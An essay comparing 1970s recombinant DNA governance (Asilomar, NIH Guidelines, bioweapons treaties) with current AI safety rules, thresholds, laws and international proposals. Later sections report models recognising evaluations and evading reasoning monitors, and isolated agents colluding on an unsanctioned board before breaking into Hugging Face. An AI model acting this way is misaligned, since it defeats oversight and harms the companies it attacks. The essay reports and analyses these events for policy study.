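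The scientists who wrote the safety rules also left weapons to the Biological Weapons Convention. The Asilomar organisers cited the convention as their reason for keeping weapons off the agenda, and Russell found that the bodies that later developed safety procedures never seriously considered deliberate misuse either. COGENE's instructions mentioned misuse, but the committee spent its time on guidelines, training and risk studies. The scientists therefore relied on a treaty with no means of checking whether states complied.

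Imperiale and Casadevall judge the convention more favourably. They write that it set limits "that have kept us safe from biological warfare", and point out that there has been no documented biological attack by one state on another in 50 years. Their editorial does not mention the Soviet programme. The convention may have helped prevent attacks, but their absence could also reflect fear of retaliation or the difficulty of controlling a germ once released. The lack of attacks is not evidence that states stopped developing the weapons. The convention did make the Soviet work illegal, which gave other governments grounds to demand that it end once they knew about it.

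A treaty on laboratory gene splicing would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme either. Proposals at the time called for common safety standards, which the Soviet Union already had on paper, and for a board of inquiry that Teichmann himself thought would be powerless. Only intrusive inspections might have helped, and governments had not accepted those even to control weapons.

Inspectors would also have struggled to tell defensive work from offensive work, because the first steps in the laboratory could look the same. A researcher might clone the gene for a toxin to develop a vaccine, which the convention allows, or to produce the toxin as a weapon, which it forbids. In 1982 two American scientists, Richard Goldstein and Richard Novick, sent the RAC and their colleagues a proposal against using gene cloning to build biological weapons, a use they called "the most serious biohazard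 imaginable for this technology". In February 1984 the RAC approved a plan by two microbiologists in the US military's medical corps to clone the gene for a toxin similar to one that causes dysentery. Outsiders at least knew about this plan and could object, because the researchers had to bring it to a committee that worked largely in public.

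## Whether the precedent holds for AI safety rules

Writers on AI have used Asilomar and the NIH Guidelines to argue for voluntary principles, government regulation and an international ban on some research. Critics cite the same episode as a warning. AI companies work under very different conditions from the molecular biologists of the 1970s, so the history supports some of these arguments much better than others.

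### What writers on AI take from the case

In 2015 Grace studied the Asilomar conference to see whether work on AI safety was unrealistically ambitious. Alexander Berger of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had told her why the work looked unpromising to him. He said that the danger was unlike earlier ones, the predictions were complicated, and few eminent scientists were worried. He added that much of the work would be useless if the danger proved unreal, that nobody could learn by trial and error, and that people were starting 15 years or more in advance. If people at Asilomar had achieved something despite the same difficulties, those difficulties would be less discouraging.

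Grace found that the biologists had faced most of them, though spliced genes were a less novel danger than advanced AI. She also found two clear differences. Leading molecular biologists warned about the risks of their own field, whereas AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk. The conference also dealt with experiments that people were about to do, not with dangers 15 years away.

Both differences have narrowed since then. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Of the respondents, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The paper also reports that some independent experts expect AI to automate AI research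 between 2028 and 2033.

Grace found that Berg, Watson and Singer had all noticed that scientists tended to believe their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Robert Pollack, who had telephoned Berg to object to the tumour-virus experiment, said he would probably have rationalised away the same worry about his own work. This finding should carry over to AI because it concerns how people judge their own work, and it is a reason not to let a developer be the only judge of its own AI system.

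In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, held an invitation-only conference at Asilomar that followed the format of the recombinant DNA conference there. It produced 23 voluntary principles for AI, which several thousand AI researchers signed, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020).

The 2017 principles had little else in common with the rules of the 1970s, which specified the exact precautions required for work with frog DNA. Blue and Hogan find many of the AI principles vague or inconsistent. The principle on personal data, for instance, covers data that people generate but not data that others collect about them.

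The institute also called for a pause, but only in March 2023, six years after the conference. Its open letter asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed, yet no leading developer announced a pause. The letter asked companies to stop improving their main product, whereas the Berg letter had asked scientists to postpone a few kinds of experiment, many of which they had not begun.

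Blue and Hogan argue that the institute copied Asilomar's worst feature, letting the people developing a technology define its dangers. They also think it abandoned one of the meeting's strengths, a focus on practical risks that the participants understood. In their view, talk of extinction distracts from documented harms such as surveillance, discrimination and growing corporate power. They quote Berg's 2008 warning that once company scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for publicly funded scientists and the public to agree on how to regulate it.

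Their criticism of who set the agenda is persuasive, but they treat loss of control as speculation about the distant future, which is harder to defend after 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into another company's computers.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses Asilomar to answer opponents of regulation who argue that rules that slow AI development also slow safety research, because researchers can only learn to control advanced AI by experimenting on it. Abiri writes that biologists paused, assessed the risks and sorted experiments into tiers, and then did decades of valuable research without a documented public health incident.

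The history supports Abiri's main point, because graded rules let most research continue. But his claim that the controls did not sacrifice scientific progress goes too far, since American hepatitis researchers, for example, fell about a year behind two European groups. The clean safety record is also weak evidence that controls would work for AI, because ordinary gene splicing turned out to carry very little danger.

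Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published Grace's study, draw on Asilomar for a more ambitious purpose. They have drafted an agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, and inspectors would monitor runs above 10²². Owners would have to keep AI chips in monitored facilities if a group of them exceeded the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

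The draft would also prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept such prohibitions voluntarily, especially when they face new dangers they are unsure they can contain. In 1975 biologists accepted a short list of banned experiments, but they could carry on with nearly everything else and expected the bans to be temporary. The proposed agreement would stop the leading AI companies from pursuing their central aim, potentially for decades. Its inspection and enforcement provisions draw on nuclear arms control, a better source of precedents because the NIH Guidelines had no inspectors abroad and few at home.

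*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) presents Asilomar as a precedent for restricting the spread of dangerous knowledge. The comparison is inexact because the biologists restricted experiments but kept publishing their methods. The paper also cites later disputes over bird flu experiments, which are a closer precedent because they concerned publication.

### What the anniversary meeting recommended

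In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to mark the conference's fiftieth anniversary, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The use of AI in biology was one of five themes. Participants spent three months drafting "entreaties". The organisers did not seek a single statement, and published the 27 entreaties that at least a tenth of attendees had endorsed. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes the results.

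The entreaty on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, warns that AI could make accidents more likely and help people develop biological weapons. It proposes "data access levels" for AI models, adapted from the graded laboratory levels of the 1970s, with tighter restrictions on riskier models. It also proposes better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, including sequences newly designed by AI, and confidential records of those orders. Its drafters cautioned that access levels alone would not be enough.

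The working group had seen why with Evo 2, a model that reads and writes genetic sequences. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect people out of its training data. According to Rice University, a user added such data back and posted the altered model online within a month of Evo 2's publication. The developers' safeguard resembled Sydney Brenner's crippled bacterium, which was meant to be too weak to do harm if it escaped, but anyone with a copy of the model could restore what the developers had left out.

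Bloomfield, Black and colleagues have since expanded the proposal for data controls in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, and report that more than 100 researchers endorsed the original appeal. Under their plan, most biological data would stay open and only the small part that materially increases the danger of misuse would need protection, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, a critic's blog post, complains that the meeting produced no consensus on AI. Both accounts can be right, because 100 endorsements would be about a third of the participants. The appeal also concerns biology, so it is of little help in judging whether developers can control a general-purpose AI system.

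### Money and commercial stakes

The NIH could enforce its rules because it paid for most of the research. No public agency pays for most AI research. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026 and Alphabet, Google's parent company, up to $205 billion.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) suggests a private substitute. Developers would sign contracts accepting outside supervision, and investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers would refuse to deal with developers that did not. The paper concedes that a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a company facing a costly stop could withdraw from it or move the work abroad. It therefore treats contracts as a way to build expertise while legislators write laws. The NIH had the same difficulty with companies that took no grants.

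Governments have other ways to pressure AI developers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and let them return on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats this as licensing in practice, although the executive order behind the government's testing framework disclaims any licensing requirement.

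That is a stronger power than the NIH ever had over companies, but the government uses it less openly. Fredrickson held a public hearing and published his reasons. In November 2026 the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Commercial pressure is also much greater than it was in 1974, when nobody sold anything made by gene splicing. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, November 2026). A company with that much revenue loses far more by waiting than a university laboratory did.

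Still, a profit motive does not always work against safety rules. Grace found that companies followed the NIH Guidelines more rigorously than most universities, because they had more money for safety and strong reasons to comply. In 1975 a lawyer's talk about hypothetical lawsuits alarmed the scientists at Asilomar, and AI developers may now be starting to face actual legal pressure. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on another company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

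### A large profession with a few leading developers

Most leaders in recombinant DNA research knew one another, and Berg could gather the people he needed around a table. According to Grace, the astronomer Martin Rees suspects that the field's small size made voluntary agreement easier in 1975. AI is a far larger profession, and signatures from thousands of its members have not stopped any company from training a model.

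Far fewer organisations can build the most advanced systems, however, so an effective agreement would need fewer parties than the size of the profession suggests. But the people who are worried do not necessarily control what their employers do. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many staff at both companies doubt that their strongest internal models can be safely released. Berg could shelve his own experiment, but an employee of an AI company usually has to persuade executives, who answer to investors.

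*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) points to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior researchers from different countries discuss extreme risks and press for common standards. The closest counterpart in the 1970s was EMBO's advisory committee, whose members could take shared advice to their own governments. EMBO's members also ran many of the laboratories that would have to follow the advice.

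### Tests that a model can recognise

The NIH relaxed its rules for ordinary experiments partly because researchers could test the hazard, for instance by giving mice bacteria that carried tumour-virus DNA. Those results stayed useful for years because laboratories kept using the same bacterial strain.

AI developers also run tests, but a good result for one model may not hold for the next, which can have new abilities. Unlike a bacterium, a model can also affect the result by behaving differently because it is being tested. *Who Can Say No?* describes the problem as a checked system "that can read the check and plan around it". According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading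 monitors that read its reasoning.

This weakens the most attractive part of the NIH precedent, which was to start with strict rules and loosen them as evidence accumulated. If a model can tell a test from real use, a good test result is less reassuring than a mouse without a tumour, though a bad result is still informative. Tests can therefore justify tightening AI rules more easily than relaxing them, unless researchers find a way to make tests harder to recognise or to examine a model's intentions directly.

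### What developers can contain

AI developers contain their agents with restricted computer networks, limits on what an agent may do, and monitoring, much as biologists contained their experiments with physical barriers and weakened organisms. These controls failed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

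Molecular biologists called their pause without having seen a containment failure. AI developers have now seen one, so they can base their case for precautions partly on experience.

In one respect, though, AI is easier to control than gene splicing was. Gene splicing soon needed only materials anyone could buy, as Berg told Grace. Training the most advanced AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips made by very few companies. Scher and colleagues argue that governments could therefore find the chips and monitor their use.

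The advantage applies to building a model but much less to what happens afterwards, since anyone who obtains a finished model can copy and alter it. It may also shrink as better methods let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computing. A ban on research into such methods would be harder to police than a limit on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments might check compliance with such a ban.

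### Rivalry between states

Competition in the 1970s was mostly between scientists in allied countries who wanted to publish first, but it still pushed countries with stricter rules towards the looser rules of others. Governments themselves are competing over AI, and many officials treat a lead in AI as a matter of national security.

Abiri describes how this becomes an argument against regulation. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President J. D. Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. That May the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Its supporters warned that without it the country would lose the AI race to China, but the ban did not become law. Abiri replies that a lead gained by dropping safeguards would not last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine to two per cent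 in thirteen months.

Small gaps also mean that a country loses more by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause. That makes a joint agreement more valuable, but it also gives each side a strong reason to suspect the other of cheating.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers have concluded from early plans for controlling atomic weapons that rivals will not see a scheme as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Some Europeans suspected that the 1974 pause would do this for the United States, but they accepted American rules once they could do the same experiments on the same terms. To accept AI rules, a Chinese government would have to believe that they offered it comparable terms.

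Agreement may still be possible despite rivalry. In November 2026 an essay from *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival (*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*). But an essay does not commit a government to anything, and even taking part in talks does not guarantee restraint. The Soviet Union joined international discussions on safe gene splicing while its secret weapons programme used the same techniques.

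### From company thresholds to law

The closest counterparts to the NIH's graded levels are AI developers' own risk thresholds. Anthropic published an early version in September 2023, with "AI Safety Levels" loosely modelled on biosafety levels for laboratories. Models with more dangerous abilities need stricter security and safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

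Governments then began to write such thresholds into official rules. Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, signatories that develop the most capable models agree to define tiers of risk and decide in advance what they will do when a model reaches each one. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

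California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The table compares them with the NIH Guidelines.

| | NIH Guidelines | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | NIH, for everyone | Each developer | Each developer | Each developer |
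| Whom the rules cover | Laboratories with NIH money | Signatories, though the AI Act also binds others | Large developers | Large developers |
| Main sanction | Loss of funding | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | June 1976 | AI Act duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

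These rules have spread about as quickly as the NIH Guidelines did in the 1970s. The Guidelines reached many countries within three years, and company thresholds went from one developer's policy to binding law in about two. Legislators also borrowed from each other. California and New York both apply their laws to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a figure that President Biden had used in a 2023 executive order. The number is as arbitrary as the ten-litre limit on bacterial cultures, so the match is good evidence of copying. The EU uses a lower threshold, presuming that a model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵.

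However, governments copied different things in the two cases. Countries that adopted the NIH Guidelines took over their containment levels, so a biologist in Zurich and one in California needed similar laboratories for the same experiment. The AI laws mostly require a company to set thresholds, publish them and follow them, so two developers can obey the same law while drawing the line for a dangerous model in different places. This makes the rules easier to adopt and update, but it also leaves the main judgement to the developers, who are the people most likely to underestimate the danger, as Berg and Pollack noticed in their own field.

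The 1977 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, instead required every laboratory to follow the NIH's standards. An AI law could do the same if a public institute wrote common thresholds. Without them, a company can obey the rules by publishing weak limits and keeping to them.

### Red lines, a lawsuit and the Manchester Compact

Some researchers want governments to agree on limits directly. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on unacceptable uses and behaviour of AI. Scher and colleagues report that later that year tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it.

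The NIH's list of banned experiments worked as a red line because a biologist could tell whether a gene came from a forbidden virus. The 2025 call gave examples such as letting AI control nuclear weapons, and left governments to settle the list. A rule on who may launch a missile could be about as clear as the NIH's ban on smallpox DNA. A rule against building an AI system that people cannot control would be far harder to apply, because developers might not know they had crossed the line until afterward.

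Antitrust law can hinder companies that try to agree on limits among themselves, an obstacle academic biologists did not face. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one.

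The suit's claims are unproven, but the legal risk could discourage companies from coordinating even if they win. The Berg letter called for postponing research, not for holding back a product that customers were paying for. Companies that later followed the NIH Guidelines were each complying with a public body's rules, so they did not need an agreement with their rivals. AI companies would be legally safer if a government set the limits.

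Britain has proposed that governments start with principles. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain will promote the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. This timetable runs past the deadline set by the red-lines call.

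*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reported that Burnham has indicated the international principles should come before a British AI bill. In the 1970s, by contrast, Britain had a working scheme for recombinant DNA before the European Commission proposed common rules. Principles without a domestic scheme give other governments less to copy. Independent checking is the part of the compact most likely to change behaviour, because company thresholds depend heavily on the developer's own judgement.

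### Which similarities carry weight

The most useful similarity is in how rules spread. In both fields, officials who had to act quickly borrowed an existing text, without a treaty. This is good evidence that a clear, detailed AI standard from a leading country could spread widely. The same history suggests that if that country later relaxed the standard, others would too, and AI developers have more to gain from looser rules than biologists did.

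The voluntary pause of 1974 is a weaker guide for AI safety rules because it was short and involved no large business. The clean safety record is an even weaker guide.

The clearest evidence for a more favourable comparison would be a leading developer withholding a profitable model because it had crossed a published threshold, while a rival was free to sell a similar one. Axios reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, but companies can delay a release for other reasons, such as cost or security. Dated records of the decisions would help to separate these motives.

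If safety tests reliably predicted how successive models behaved in real use, regulators could use the NIH's method of relaxing rules based on evidence. If American and Chinese regulators also adopted the same thresholds and let outsiders check them, rivalry would seem less of a barrier. But if one government loosened its limits and others followed within months without new safety data, that would repeat what happened with viral DNA in 1978. Later tests supported the virologists who had argued for lighter rules, but regulators who relaxed limits on AI before they had evidence could not count on the same result.
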